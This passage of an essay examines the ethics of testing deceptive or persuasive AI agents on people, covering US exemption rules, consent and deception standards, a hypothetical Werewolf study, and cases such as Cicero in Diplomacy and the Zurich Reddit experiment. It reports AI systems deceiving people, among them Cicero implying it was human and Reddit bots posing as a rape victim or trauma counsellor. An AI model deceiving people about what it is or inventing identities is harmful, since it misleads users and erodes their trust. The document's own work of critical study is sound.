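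Neither Canada nor the United Kingdom closes the gap completely. Canada's three federal research funders require every institution that takes their money to follow the Tri-Council Policy Statement. The policy covers all research on people under the institution's auspices, including work the funders did not pay for. Its definition of a participant leaves less room for the "about whom" argument, because it depends on whether a person's data or responses help to answer the research question, as those of Cicero's opponents plainly did. The policy has no exemption for online games. One or two members of the ethics board normally review a low-risk study. The policy does not cover a private company with no ties to such an institution.

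UK law requires ethics review for certain kinds of medical research, such as clinical trials of medicines, but no general statute requires it for a game study. For other research, the duty comes from universities' own policies and research funders' grant conditions. British academics would therefore normally need approval to test a Werewolf agent on volunteers, whereas a games studio would not.

### The exemption for online games

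Even if the rule binds the institution and people will play, the study may avoid full review under an exemption for "benign behavioral interventions", 45 CFR 46.104(d)(3), which federal agencies added in the 2017 revision. The first example in the Social Security Administration's text is "having the subjects play an online game".

Online games are exempt only under certain conditions. The participants must be adults who agree in advance to both the intervention and the data collection. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless and not physically invasive. It must be unlikely to have a significant lasting effect, and the researchers must have no reason to expect that participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. The data must come from spoken or written responses, including data entry, or from audiovisual recording. If the records identify people and a leak could damage them,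 for instance in their job or reputation, a board must do a limited review of the privacy safeguards. A further condition applies when researchers mislead participants about the study itself.

SACHRP interpreted these conditions in July 2017 recommendations that HHS published. The committee took "brief" to mean a few minutes to a few hours, all on a single day. If researchers can separate the intervention from the data collection, only the intervention has to be that short. In one of the committee's examples, volunteers spend an hour on a computer exercise and four hours on memory tests, and the study qualifies. In another, nursing-home residents hear music every night for two weeks. The committee found the music harmless but the study too long. In a game of Diplomacy, the play produces the data, so all of the play has to fit within the limit.

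Cicero's 40 games lasted 72 hours in total, or about 1.8 hours each. No opponent played in all of them. With six opponents per game, 82 people filled 240 seats, so the average person played about three games and spent a little over five hours on them. Under the committee's interpretation, one game would be brief, but three games on different evenings between August and October would not be. A team could try treating each game as a separate intervention, but that would be awkward for researchers who ranked players on their results across the league.

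To use this exemption for a league on a hobby site, the team would also need some way of knowing that the players, who often use pseudonyms, are adults. The players would have to know that research was going on. The committee set a low bar for this, since people who know about data collection before they choose to do a computer task may count as having agreed. But it ruled out a study that secretly altered the timing of a pedestrian crossing and filmed the people who used it. Players who didn't know that their league was part of an experiment would be in much the same position. Without the exemption, a single board member might still be able to approve the study.

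An American university could probably treat a one-hour session of Werewolf, with pay and a consent form like those in Xu and colleagues' study, as exempt if all the players were adults. The players would know about the research and finish in one sitting, and the researchers would collect only typed messages and votes. Payment does not by itself prevent an exemption, since another of the rule's examples has participants divide a small sum of cash with someone else.

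Teachers College gives its researchers a worked example that closely resembles such a study. People play a 20-minute board game whose rules allow deception, and they know beforehand that they may deceive others and be deceived. The college does not regard this as the kind of deception that the exemption restricts. The study fails to qualify only because participants wear sensors for heart rate and sweat, which the exemption does not permit as a way of collecting data. If the players checked and reported their own pulse, it might qualify.

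It is less certain that a betrayal is harmless. The committee allowed for mild, brief discomfort, such as boredom or nerves about performing well, and thought a set of computer games would probably be benign "depending on the content of the games". It refused the exemption to a study with a simulated dating app in which a member of the research team turns down every student. The students knew the researchers were hiding something, but the study was designed to make them feel rejected, and the committee expected shame and humiliation. Losing Tunis to a broken promise is a normal part of Diplomacy. A study would be much closer to the dating app if a team built an agent to win a player's friendship over several hours and then measured the player's distress when it attacked.

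### Federal oversight since 2025

According to HHS, the committee that supplied these readings ceased to exist on 31 March 2025. Its recommendations remain online and boards can still use them, but the committee wrote them before people could easily find themselves playing against a language model that talks like a person. OHRP has also shrunk. Steinbrook (2025), in *Outrage of the Month*, a column for the consumer group Public Citizen, put its staff at about 10, compared with about 40 at full staffing, and noted that the office had never had the resources for many inspections. Defino (2025), in *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule*, reported that HHS dismissed the office's director, Molly Klote, in July 2025, just after she had arranged for a new staff member to study parts of the 2018 rule.

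The text of the rule has not changed. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed as questions for policymakers whether the rule should cover the use of identifiable private information to develop AI, and whether its protections are sufficient. A change to the rule may one day bring some game logs under closer control, but it would not affect training in which software plays against software.

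HHS appears to be planning a revision that would reduce review. Gill (2026), in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, described an entry in the government's list of forthcoming rules, in which the administration argues that the current framework "no longer reflects the realities of modern research". butterchurn and Adaptive Arachnid (2026), in *Do you trust the Trump regime to rewrite the ethical standards*, wrote that the proposal would create more exceptions to board review. All three writers oppose the plan, which is still far from a final rule. If HHS does add exemptions, little would change for the one-hour paid game, which probably qualifies for one already. New exemptions would matter more for leagues that run for weeks, where an agent has time to build up trust before it breaks a promise.

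## What players consent to when the game allows lying

Anyone who joins a game of Diplomacy or poker expects opponents to mislead them. People often consent by joining an activity whose rules they know, without signing anything, but that consent has limits. A boxer who steps into the ring agrees to take punches and can't later complain of assault, but he has not agreed to fight someone with lead in his gloves. Similarly, players who accept lying as part of a game have not necessarily agreed to whatever an AI opponent tells them, so an ethics board may still have something to protect.

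Rovatsos defended bluffing by game-playing agents only if the human players know that the AI can bluff them too. He also wanted the law to require that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, whether or not it can fool them. His condition for bluffing requires players to know both that their opponent is a machine and that it may bluff. A player who knows only that the opponent is a machine could easily assume that software plays honestly.

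### Four things a player can be wrong about

In one of its games, Cicero played Austria and broke a non-aggression agreement with the person playing Russia, who asked why, a familiar question in Diplomacy. Russia had misjudged Austria's intentions, which the rules leave every player to guess. Players fully consent to the risk of this kind of mistake when they join the game, however good the liar is.

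Agreeing to play a game that allows lying does not mean agreeing to be misled about what the opponent is. *AI Deception*, by Park and colleagues, describes a game in which Cicero's servers failed for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, Cicero gave an excuse that implied it was a person with a girlfriend. A human player might also invent an excuse for going quiet, and the other players would have little reason to complain. But Cicero's excuse also supported the false belief that it was human.

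People who play under pseudonyms accept that they don't know who their opponents are. The stranger playing Turkey might be a schoolteacher or a former champion. A defender could argue that this acceptance extends to machines, but agreeing to play an unknown person doesn't mean agreeing to play something that may not be a person. The defender's argument will get stronger if players come to expect machines on every site, because what people agree to depends partly on what they expect. Even then, it would not justify falsely assuring players that everyone in the game is human.

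Players can also be unaware that a study is taking place. Someone might know that Turkey is a program but assume it is the website's practice opponent, not realising that a laboratory is analysing the conversation. Or they might know about the study but be wrong about its purpose. For example, a team could say it is measuring how well an agent plays when it is really measuring how easily the agent changes people's votes. In both cases the researchers mislead the player, and the game's rules don't permit this because the researchers aren't playing.

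Researchers can, however, change the rules to make hiding a program's identity part of the game. If everyone knows that some players may be programs and that a program may claim to be human, that claim becomes one more bluff for players to detect. The researchers still have to tell players about the study itself.

### What the rules let researchers hide

According to eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, the government's online copy of the Common Rule, the exemption that covers online games doesn't apply to a study that deceives people "regarding the nature or purposes of the research" unless they authorise the deception in advance. To do so, they must agree to take part after being told that they will be unaware of the study's nature or purposes, or misled about them, but the researchers don't have to say what they are hiding.

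Few review boards would likely accept the argument that an opponent's identity is a detail of the procedure and not part of the "nature" of the research. William & Mary, a university in Virginia, has a guide for its researchers called *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception*. Its first example of deception is a study in which researchers tell participants they are competing against another participant when they are playing a computer.

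The federal advisory committee whose recommendations HHS published in 2017 gave an example of authorised deception: a study of whether suggesting a tip affects how satisfied restaurant customers are. Customers who phone for a table agree to fill in an anonymous survey after their meal. They know that they will learn certain things about the research only at the end, but they don't know what the survey is about or that the researchers will randomly assign them a bill with or without a suggested tip. The committee found the study exempt. Knowing the purpose could affect customers' answers, and both kinds of bill are ordinary.

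Authorisation means only that people agreed to have information withheld from them. The intervention must also be benign, and the dating-app study failed that requirement even though its students had agreed in the same way. The committee expected even the debriefing, the explanation after the study, to humiliate many of them.

A study that cannot use the exemption may still go ahead if a board waives or alters the usual consent. Under 45 CFR 46.116(f), the board must find that:

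- the research involves no more than minimal risk;
- the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver or alteration;
- if they use identifiable private information, they could not practicably use it without identifiers;
- the waiver or alteration will not harm participants' rights and welfare;
- participants will receive further relevant information afterwards, whenever that is appropriate.

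Minimal risk means that any harm or discomfort is no more likely or severe than in daily life or routine examinations. Losing a game to a stranger's broken promise would usually qualify. The second condition is harder to meet. Guidance from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP) explains that the research itself must be impracticable without the waiver, so difficulty in getting consent, such as the tedium of messaging every member of a gaming site, is not enough. The team has to explain why it could not answer its research question if players knew about the study.

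A board's power to alter consent is also limited. It may let researchers leave out particular items, such as the study's purpose, but it may not use an alteration to remove the general duty to tell people what a reasonable person would want to know before deciding whether to take part. Many reasonable people would want to know that one of their allies is a program, so a board that wants to let researchers keep this secret would apparently have to waive consent altogether, which is awkward when researchers could simply ask the players.

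The condition on rights may also be harder to meet than it was in 2022. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of systems such as chatbots to ensure that users know they are dealing with an AI. The Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, but it is unclear how far that exemption would apply to an agent in a public league with European members.

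### Psychologists and economists

Psychologists have long used deception in experiments, and Standard 8.07 of the American Psychological Association's (APA) code permits it within limits. They must show that the study has significant value and that no effective method without deception is feasible. They may not deceive people about research that they can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as feasible, preferably when the person finishes taking part and no later than the end of data collection, and must let participants withdraw their data. A task force is revising the code, and *Ethics Committee Presents*, a programme of APA convention sessions, listed a discussion of the current draft for August 2026.

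The standard's deadline for telling participants about the deception matters in studies that run for months. If a team tells the players in its first game about the machine, the whole league may know by the next day. Cicero's opponents learned the truth after the research was over, which fits that deadline. But the standard also allows deception only when no honest design would have worked, and it binds psychologists, while computer scientists build most of these agents.

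Experimental economists are stricter. Their norm is that researchers do not lie to participants, and some of the field's journals refuse to publish experiments that break it. The main reason is that economists study how people respond to incentives, usually by paying them according to their choices, so participants have to believe the instructions. Someone who discovers that the "other player" in one experiment was a program may doubt the next laboratory's promises about payment. The researcher who lied benefits, but the distrust affects everyone else who recruits from the same pool of people. Debriefing makes this problem worse because it tells participants that researchers lie.

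This norm fits deception-heavy games well. Economists run experiments in which participants bluff one another, because the players mislead each other while the instructions remain true. Many economists also distinguish false statements from omissions. They would accept telling participants that "some of the players may be computer programs" without saying which, but would reject falsely telling them that "all the other players are people".

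It is hard to say how much one deceptive study harms later ones, and psychologists still find volunteers. But the economists' worry seems reasonable for Diplomacy, because researchers keep returning to the same small hobby community.

### Would honesty ruin the study?

Researchers who don't want to tell participants that they are dealing with a machine usually say that people would behave differently if they knew. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a version of this claim on 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant had a short conversation with a chatbot that used facts and evidence to argue for one of 60 policies, under instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. One group saw no label. A second saw a card before the chat, and a banner throughout it, saying that the chatbot was an AI. The third saw the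 same card with the chatbot's instructions added, including the instructions to change the participant's opinion and not to reveal that aim.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among those who saw the AI label. It rose by only 6.3 points among people who also saw the chatbot's purpose and instructions. This last group argued back more in their heads and found the conversation more manipulative, but they were not noticeably angrier.

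In every group, including the one without a label, 98–99% of participants said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of the unlabelled group remembered a label they had never seen. Because participants already knew they were talking to an AI, the experiment doesn't establish that a team can label its machine without affecting the results. It cannot show what happens when someone who believes their opponent is human learns otherwise. Many of the people who played against Cicero would have been in that position.

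*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that varied whether people believed they were talking to an AI. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise, with a partner who took the opposite side. The researchers told some of them that the partner was an AI and others that it was another participant, though a language model wrote all the replies. The supposed AI persuaded people more, and they argued with it less, apparently because they thought it could not change its mind. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier work in which the belief made little difference. The evidence is mixed, but none of it suggests that a program stops being persuasive once people know what it is.

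Tomaino's design also shows when study deception is hard to avoid. To isolate the effect of believing that a partner is human, the researchers had to keep the partner the same and change only what participants believed, so they had to tell some of them something false. A team that wants to know how well its agent plays, or how often it wins an argument, does not need to mislead participants about whether their partner is human.

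Honesty about the chatbot's purpose reduced its effect from 13.1 to 6.3 points, which might be more worrying for game researchers, since many of them want to study that effect. The reduction would probably be smaller in Werewolf, where everyone already knows from the rules that some players are trying to steer the vote towards the innocent, and researchers would only be announcing that an agent may do this too. However, the experiment did not include a game.

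Someone who distrusts a chatbot in a private chat can ignore it, but six Diplomacy players who distrust a machine can agree to eliminate it first. The study would then measure how people treat machines and reveal little about how well the machine plays.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 Diplomacy games, each with two to four people and copies of the AI agent Cicero in the remaining seats. They told the players beforehand that a computer was taking part, but not which seats it held, and asked them to guess during play. Players also marked their own lies and any messages they suspected were lies.

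Cicero won 20 of the games, though it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 if every player had been equally good. The announcement did not prevent it from winning.

The players did treat Cicero differently from human opponents. They marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies, and 45 of their messages to one another. Wongkamjan and colleagues divide both numbers by all the messages people sent, which gives 3.7% and 0.6%. But people sent Cicero more than twice as many messages as they sent each other. As a share of the messages each kind of opponent received, the rates are about 5.3% and 2.0%, so people lied to Cicero between two and three times as often. They also suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages and 7.1% of those from other people. Yet by an automatic and rather error-prone measure, Cicero broke its promises to people about half as often as they broke theirs to one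 another.

These figures could reflect prejudice against a known machine or the way Cicero writes. Nobody can tell which, because there was no comparison group of players who didn't know about the computer. The design also made it hard for people to gang up on Cicero, since each game had at most four people and at least three copies of Cicero. A single announced machine among six people might have fared much worse.

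Players also got better at identifying Cicero's seat as the game went on. On a scale where 1 means perfect identification, their guesses scored 0.58 after the first turn and 0.81 by the end. People who had met Cicero in an earlier game were better at spotting it, which supports the economists' point that participants carry what they learn into the next study. Both findings are a problem for any team that hopes to hide its agent for long.

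### What a debriefing can repair

Researchers who mislead participants normally have to address the deception afterwards. William & Mary's guide divides this into debriefing, which is the general conversation at the end of a study, and "dehoaxing", which means making sure that nobody leaves with a false belief that could distress them, such as that they really failed a test on which everyone received the same invented score.

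*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on whether this works when a language model has misled people. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory, and in three of the experiments they allowed it to invent evidence.

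In the first experiment, a model without its usual safeguards argued for the theory and raised participants' belief in it by 13.6 points out of 100. These participants then read that the AI might have given them false information, and a fresh copy of a model went through the conversation with them and rebutted each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to nearly 6 points below where it started. The pattern was the same in a second experiment with an ordinary model. One participant in it was 49% confident at the start that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, 99% confident after the model argued for the theory, and 10% confident after the correction.

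So a thorough correction can more than undo a false belief, at least for the moment. The researchers measured belief straight after the correction and do not report whether the effect lasted. They also remeasured only belief in the theory under discussion, although the misleading conversations in the first experiment had raised belief in other conspiracy theories and increased trust in AI. The correction was much more thorough than the usual paragraph on a final screen, since it answered each participant's own conversation claim by claim.

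Participants left more sceptical of the theories than they arrived, which did them no harm because nearly all the theories were false. If a model had argued about which party to vote for, a correction that overshot would have pushed participants' views a second time without their asking. Reducing belief below its starting level is therefore not a complete success in every kind of study.

An ethics committee at MIT found these experiments exempt. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form warned that information in the study might not be accurate, but no one had told them that the model might argue for something false on purpose.

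In a deception-heavy game, the false belief is easier to correct. Players can be told in one line that "the player called Turkey was a program," and few will go on doubting it. But telling them afterward doesn't give back the time they spent or the chance to refuse. Some players will laugh, while others will go back over a friendly conversation and feel foolish, much as the advisory committee expected of the students on the dating app. In 2025, people became angry about an undeclared AI experiment on Reddit after they learned the truth.

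The right to withdraw data is a partial remedy, and it works badly in groups. If one player in a game of Werewolf withdraws, the others' replies still show much of what that person said. Deleting the transcript also does not remove anything the agent has already learned from the game.

### An eight-player Werewolf study

Suppose a university team has trained a Werewolf agent and wants to know how well it influences strangers. The team recruits seven adults at a time from a paid online panel and gives the agent the eighth seat. Each session lasts 75 minutes. Players use nicknames, and the team keeps their messages and votes but not their names. The advertisement describes "a study of online teamwork", and the instructions say that all eight players are people. If anyone asks, the agent claims to be human. Players privately report whom they suspect before and after each discussion, so the team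 can see whose mind the agent has changed. A closing page thanks them and confirms payment.

The session is short, harmless and limited to adults, but the plan fails almost every test about deception.

| Test | Original plan | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Consent through the game | Covers false accusations and alibis, but not the claim that everyone is human | Tell players that programs may take part and may lie about being human |
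| Exemption's deception clause | Fails: nobody agreed to let the team hide anything | Reveal the purpose, or get agreement to learn it only at the end |
| Waiver or alteration of consent | Fails: an honest study could answer the question | None, if the revised study is exempt |
| Psychologists' standard | Fails: an honest method is feasible, and nobody explains the deception | Use the honest method, explain anything withheld, and let players withdraw data |
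| Economists' norm | Fails: the instructions and the advertisement are both false | Make every statement true |
| Debriefing | Missing | Identify the programs and explain what the team measured |

The most useful change the team could make is to add this to the instructions: "Up to three of the eight players may be computer programs. Programs may lie, including about what they are." The team would then vary the number of programs from game to game, so that the statement is true and nobody can be sure how many there are. A player who believes the agent's claim to be human would then have lost a round of a game they agreed to play. The team should still forbid the agent to invent a family emergency or make other appeals to sympathy that involve life outside the game, because players would not expect those from the new instructions.

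The advertisement could say that the study is about how people and programs influence one another in Werewolf. If the team fears that players would then guard their private reports too carefully, it can copy the restaurant study and say that it will explain part of the purpose only at the end, so participants who agree have authorised the deception.

Players might still hunt for machines instead of werewolves, which a pilot can check. Seven players remain after the first night's killing, so if votes were random, a surviving program would lose the first vote about 14% of the time. In 40 games with one surviving program each, chance alone could put that rate anywhere from about 4% to 25%. A rate of 40% would suggest that players are targeting programs, but it might also mean that the agent plays badly, so the team should ask players why they voted as they did. If players say they were just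 removing the machine, the team could award points for finding werewolves but not for finding programs.

Anonymity protects privacy but complicates withdrawal. The team can't find a person's data after they leave, so the final page has to let players withdraw before then. The consent form should also explain what withdrawal removes. If the team discards a whole game whenever one person withdraws, and each of seven people has a 3% chance of doing so, it will lose about 19% of its games. It could instead delete only that person's messages and private reports and keep the vote totals, provided it tells players this at the start. For players who may know one another, the team could follow *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024), a Diplomacy study with Cicero that had board approval. Its researchers emailed each player individually and assigned pseudonyms so that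 even friends would not recognise each other.

With these changes, an American university could probably treat the study as exempt. The main uncertainty is whether the agent's tactics are benign, so a reviewer could ask to read transcripts from games between programs before any person plays.

The team might want to keep the false statement that everyone is human so it can learn, as Tomaino wanted to, whether people argue differently with the same agent when they think it is a person. It could then ask participants to agree in advance that some of what they read about the study will be untrue, and explain everything at the end. That could still qualify for the exemption and might satisfy the psychologists' standard, but not the economists' norm. If the team believes that even this warning would spoil the results, it needs a waiver from the board, and its best evidence would be the results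 of a pilot that included the warning.

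## How game and persuasion studies with people were actually handled

The eight-player Werewolf team could fix its plan before anybody played. Researchers who have tested persuasive software on people had to make the same choices in real studies, and their papers record some of what participants knew and who reviewed the plan. Ethics boards rarely publish their decisions, so the evidence is often a sentence or two from the researchers. More is known about an experiment that University of Zurich researchers ran on Reddit, because a public outcry made the university explain what its committee had advised.

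### Cicero in the league

Nobody told Cicero's opponents that an agent was in their game. But according to Bakhtin and colleagues, webDiplomacy does tell its users that the site takes part in AI research and that they can play against AI agents in certain game modes. This notice may even have misled some of the 82 people who played against Cicero, since they could reasonably conclude that the other modes had no agents.

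The researchers said they kept Cicero's presence secret to see whether it could pass as human among people who weren't looking for a machine, and to measure fairly how well it played. Success in Diplomacy depends on cooperation, and they expected players who knew about an agent to look for it and then treat it differently. They had some evidence for this from their earlier experiments with a version of the game without conversation. A number of players in those experiments said they had tried to identify the agent so they could attack it, though they often couldn't tell which player it was.

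The first reason does require secrecy, but a board could have asked whether the answer was worth deceiving people for, given that Meta's main claim was about how well Cicero played. The test was also weak. The technology site Gizmodo reported that the researchers saw no in-game messages suggesting that players suspected an AI, but a Diplomacy player who suspects an ally has good reason to keep quiet about it.

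The second reason justifies hiding which seat Cicero held, but the researchers also hid its presence in the league. Cicero's planner assumed that opponents did not know which player was a bot, or whether their game contained one. The league could have told all its players in August that a bot would join some games before mid-October, without breaking this assumption in any particular game. Players who disliked the idea could have sat out for eight weeks. Some of the others would have tried to identify the bot, which would have made the measurement less clean, though they would often have been looking in games that had none.

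After the trial, the researchers told every participant about Cicero, asked for consent to publish their conversations with it, and offered ways to contact the team. They took this procedure from an earlier study. Because the request came after the trial, players could consent only to publication, not to taking part. Players who refused could keep their conversations from being published, but the supplementary material still lists the average score and number of games for every player who met Cicero.

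For most players the harm was probably slight. *Human level full press diplomacy some bare facts*, a summary posted online the day Meta announced Cicero, mentions that its writer had played Diplomacy twice and that one of those games caused distrust that continued outside it. That game was among friends, though, and strangers playing anonymously have less to lose.

The ethics section of Bakhtin and colleagues' supplementary material does not name an ethics board, but it shows that the team had thought about the players. Software removed personal details from live conversations before they reached the agent, and filters stopped most toxic messages. The team also noticed that Cicero tended to call other players "he", because it had learned from games in which only 1% of the pronouns were feminine, and warned that it might misgender people, a problem a board could easily have missed. However,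 the people who judged secrecy necessary also needed the result, so an outsider would have been better placed to ask whether a notice to the whole league would be enough.

### The same agent, announced

Wongkamjan and colleagues had approval from a review board and told their players that a computer was taking part. They recruited people from Diplomacy forums, explained the study's purpose, obtained consent and let anyone withdraw. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the work, so the Common Rule applied. The researchers paid each person at least $70 for a game of about three hours. People filled 69 seats over the 24 games, so the payments totaled at least $4,830.

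Telling players about the study also let the researchers collect data that a covert trial could not have. Before each round of talks, players entered the moves they were planning, and the researchers compared these with the players' final moves. If Germany planned to enter the North Sea, England suggested Sweden, and Germany went to Sweden, the researchers counted this as successful persuasion by England. Players also labeled their own lies, which players in an ordinary league game would not do without being told why.

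The games produced 27,665 messages. People and Cicero each tried to persuade in roughly 8% of their messages, but people acted on 21.1% of the suggestions they got from one another and 10.9% of Cicero's. In separate games between copies of Cicero, the ability to talk made little difference to the result. The most useful form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said of Cicero's messages, "If you pay attention to what it's saying over the game, it's garbage," in Lee (2024), *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, a news article from his university.

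Cicero, the agent that caused the most alarm about deception in games, was less persuasive than the people it beat, and by the researchers' automatic measure it also broke fewer promises. Suspicion may explain part of the difference in persuasion, since these players knew about the machine and grew better at spotting it. Still, a reviewer who had relied on the headlines would have overestimated Cicero's ability to manipulate people. This is a reason to let such studies go ahead if they are honest with participants, because they provide measurements that reviewers lack.

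The board might have questioned the claim in the paper's ethics statement that taking part involved no risks or discomforts. Of the 42 responses to a survey question about whether participants enjoyed talking with the AIs, 52% disagreed and 14% agreed. A dull conversation is a very small discomfort, but a consent form for a three-hour game built on betrayal should tell people to expect some discomfort.

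In a simpler setting, Facebook's researchers paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to divide up books, hats and balls with the company's negotiation agent in 2017. This was the agent that learned to feign interest in items. Facebook said that most people in its experiments did not realise they were talking to a bot. The mistake probably did them no harm, as the conversations were short and about imaginary goods. But Facebook could easily have added a line to the instructions telling workers that some partners were programs.

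### Undisclosed accounts on Reddit

Members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million users, post opinions and invite others to argue against them. If a reply changes their mind, they award its writer a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, the Zurich researchers used accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary members to post replies written by language models. The forum bans undisclosed AI content, and the researchers did not ask its moderators for permission.

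The researchers, who remained anonymous, described their method in a draft called *Can AI Change Your View?* They randomly assigned each new post to one of three treatments:

- In the generic version, the models saw only the post.
- In the personalised version, another model first read the member's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
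- In the third version, the replies came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

The software wrote 16 replies to each post, and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. An account then posted the winner, usually after about 15 minutes, because a faster reply might have looked suspicious. A member of the team checked all the comments for harmful or unethical content.

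Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reports that one account posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Members of the forum expect people to try to change their minds, much as Diplomacy players expect broken promises, so the attempt to persuade was not a secret. But they had not agreed to debate an opponent with a false identity, and no forum rule makes lying about oneself part of the debate.

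Members gave deltas to 18.0% of the personalised replies, 16.8% of the generic ones and 9.0% of those from the specially trained model, compared with 2.7% of human comments. The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only the 478 that were not later deleted, leaving out more than half. If members were more likely to delete a post after an argument that failed to persuade them, the true success rates would be lower.

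Profiling, the most intrusive part of the design, raised the success rate by only 1.2 percentage points, well within the margin of error. A board could have asked the team to try the generic version first and to profile members only if they had good reason to continue, which would have spared about a third of the members from profiling.

Published counts of the comments differ. The moderators put the total at about 1,700, but the archive they later released contains 1,532, from 33 of the 34 accounts. The missing account and deleted comments could each explain part of the gap, though neither explanation is confirmed. The draft gives a lower figure, 1,061, probably because the team wrote it while the experiment was running. The researchers also mentioned 10 to 15 posts a day, which must be the combined output of all the active accounts, since it comes to between 1,200 and 1,800 over four months.

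### The committee's advice

The Ethics Committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the plan in 2024, university spokeswoman Melanie Nyfeler told the *Washington Post* (Ho, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). The study, which involved chatbots in online forums, was one of four in a project on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. The committee warned that the study would be "exceptionally" challenging, and said the researchers should inform participants as much as possible and fully comply with the platform's rules. But the committee's assessments are only recommendations, and the researchers are responsible for what they do.

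The researchers said the committee had reviewed and approved their approach and accepted that asking for consent beforehand was impractical. Both accounts could be true, since a committee can express reservations and still let a project proceed. Either way, the committee identified the two main problems before the experiment began, and the team went ahead without solving either. An American board could have made its approval conditional on those two points.

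Within two weeks of the start, Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts from other users. The team continued with the remaining 13. A committee that required reports of unexpected problems would have learned of the bans and had another chance to step in.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the members on 26 April. Someone who had argued with one of the accounts in November did not find out for about five months. The moderators complained to the university, which gave the principal investigator a formal warning but declined to block publication, calling the risks "minimal" and the insights important.

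That position lasted only a few days in practice. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. By 30 April, the researchers had decided not to publish, and the committee was planning a stricter review process that included coordinating with online communities before an experiment.

### The researchers' defence and the replies

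The researchers argued that they could not have done the study any other way. Earlier experiments on persuasion by language models took place in artificial settings, often with paid participants who knew they were being watched. People who have consented to a persuasion study may be more guarded than the targets of a real influence campaign, who get no warning. The researchers also pointed out that members of this forum ask for counterarguments, and that the study's comments were a tiny share of the 7,000 or so posted there each day.

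Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen" and cited the members' reaction as evidence of harm. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried more about the forum itself, because people who suspect they are arguing with bots may stop arguing in good faith. Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, told Ho he felt violated, though he thought the researchers meant well and were right about the challenges AI poses. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at the University of Oxford, accepted that a study's high social value can justify deception, but said researchers should involve the communities they study.

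The need for realism is a reason to keep individual members uninformed for a time, since nobody can measure how unsuspecting people respond by warning them first. It does not explain why the researchers also kept the moderators uninformed. The moderators often work with researchers who approach them first, and they could have announced that some accounts would be part of a study over the coming months. They have said they would have refused this study, but as one reader commented under the Retraction Watch article, expecting a refusal is not an acceptable reason for failing to ask.

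The reader also suggested that the team could have set up its own forum with looser rules. The team might have struggled to attract members, which shows how much the experiment relied on a community that other people had built. OpenAI used the same forum differently, testing how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of the discussions without posting anything to members. Such a test avoids misleading anyone on the forum, but it can't show whether a real person would change their mind.

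The invented identities were also not necessary for realism, since a model can argue about teachers' pay without claiming to be a teacher. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 archived comments and found that the software claimed some identity of its own, such as a nationality, profession or experience, in 42.9% of them. Claims of trauma are only part of this total. The software appealed to personal experience in 64.7% of the comments and cited outside sources, such as laws or research, in 74.8%. Almost all the comments (93.3%) contained some disagreement or correction, but most also conceded something.

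A language model did the labelling, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The researchers checked 100 of its identity labels and found no systematic errors. They checked its cognitive-bias labels more thoroughly, using two human annotators and 400 examples. In their summary, they overstate one result by singling out confirmation bias as especially common, although their own table finds it in 24.4% of comments, fifth among the eight biases they looked for. Their comparison with human comments is indirect, because it relies on earlier studies of other threads.

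The figure for invented identities is the most useful for a reviewer because someone on the team had supposedly checked every comment. At 10 to 15 comments a day, the checker had plenty of time to read them properly, but evidently looked for harmful arguments and did not count a false life story as harmful. A board could have prevented this by adding a one-line condition that the software make no claims about who it is. Jaidka and Ahmed recommend an explicit ban of this kind and consultation with the community. They write that their own analysis did not need board review because it dealt only with public posts by software.

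### Shorter secrets

Other persuasion studies have hidden much less, or for a much shorter time. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran their experiment on chatbot labels with approval from the University of Bamberg's review board. Participants had consented to a study, but two groups did not know during their one conversation with the chatbot that it had been instructed to persuade them. At the end of the survey, the researchers told everyone about these instructions and explained all three versions of the experiment.

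*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a study in which a chatbot tried to persuade people while sometimes receiving data on their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four conversations about everyday opinions. The chatbot received the data in one of the first two, and the researchers told participants that it could only after both had ended. Participants could then decide whether to continue, and the researchers repeated the comparison in the last two conversations.

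In this arrangement, the uninformed conversations always came first, because people cannot forget what they have been told, so tiredness or practice could account for some of the difference between the two halves. A board could accept this weakness or suggest using separate groups, though separate groups would leave some participants uninformed until the end. It might also ask the researchers to withhold less, by telling participants from the start that the software may use their body signals, but not in which conversations.

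### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

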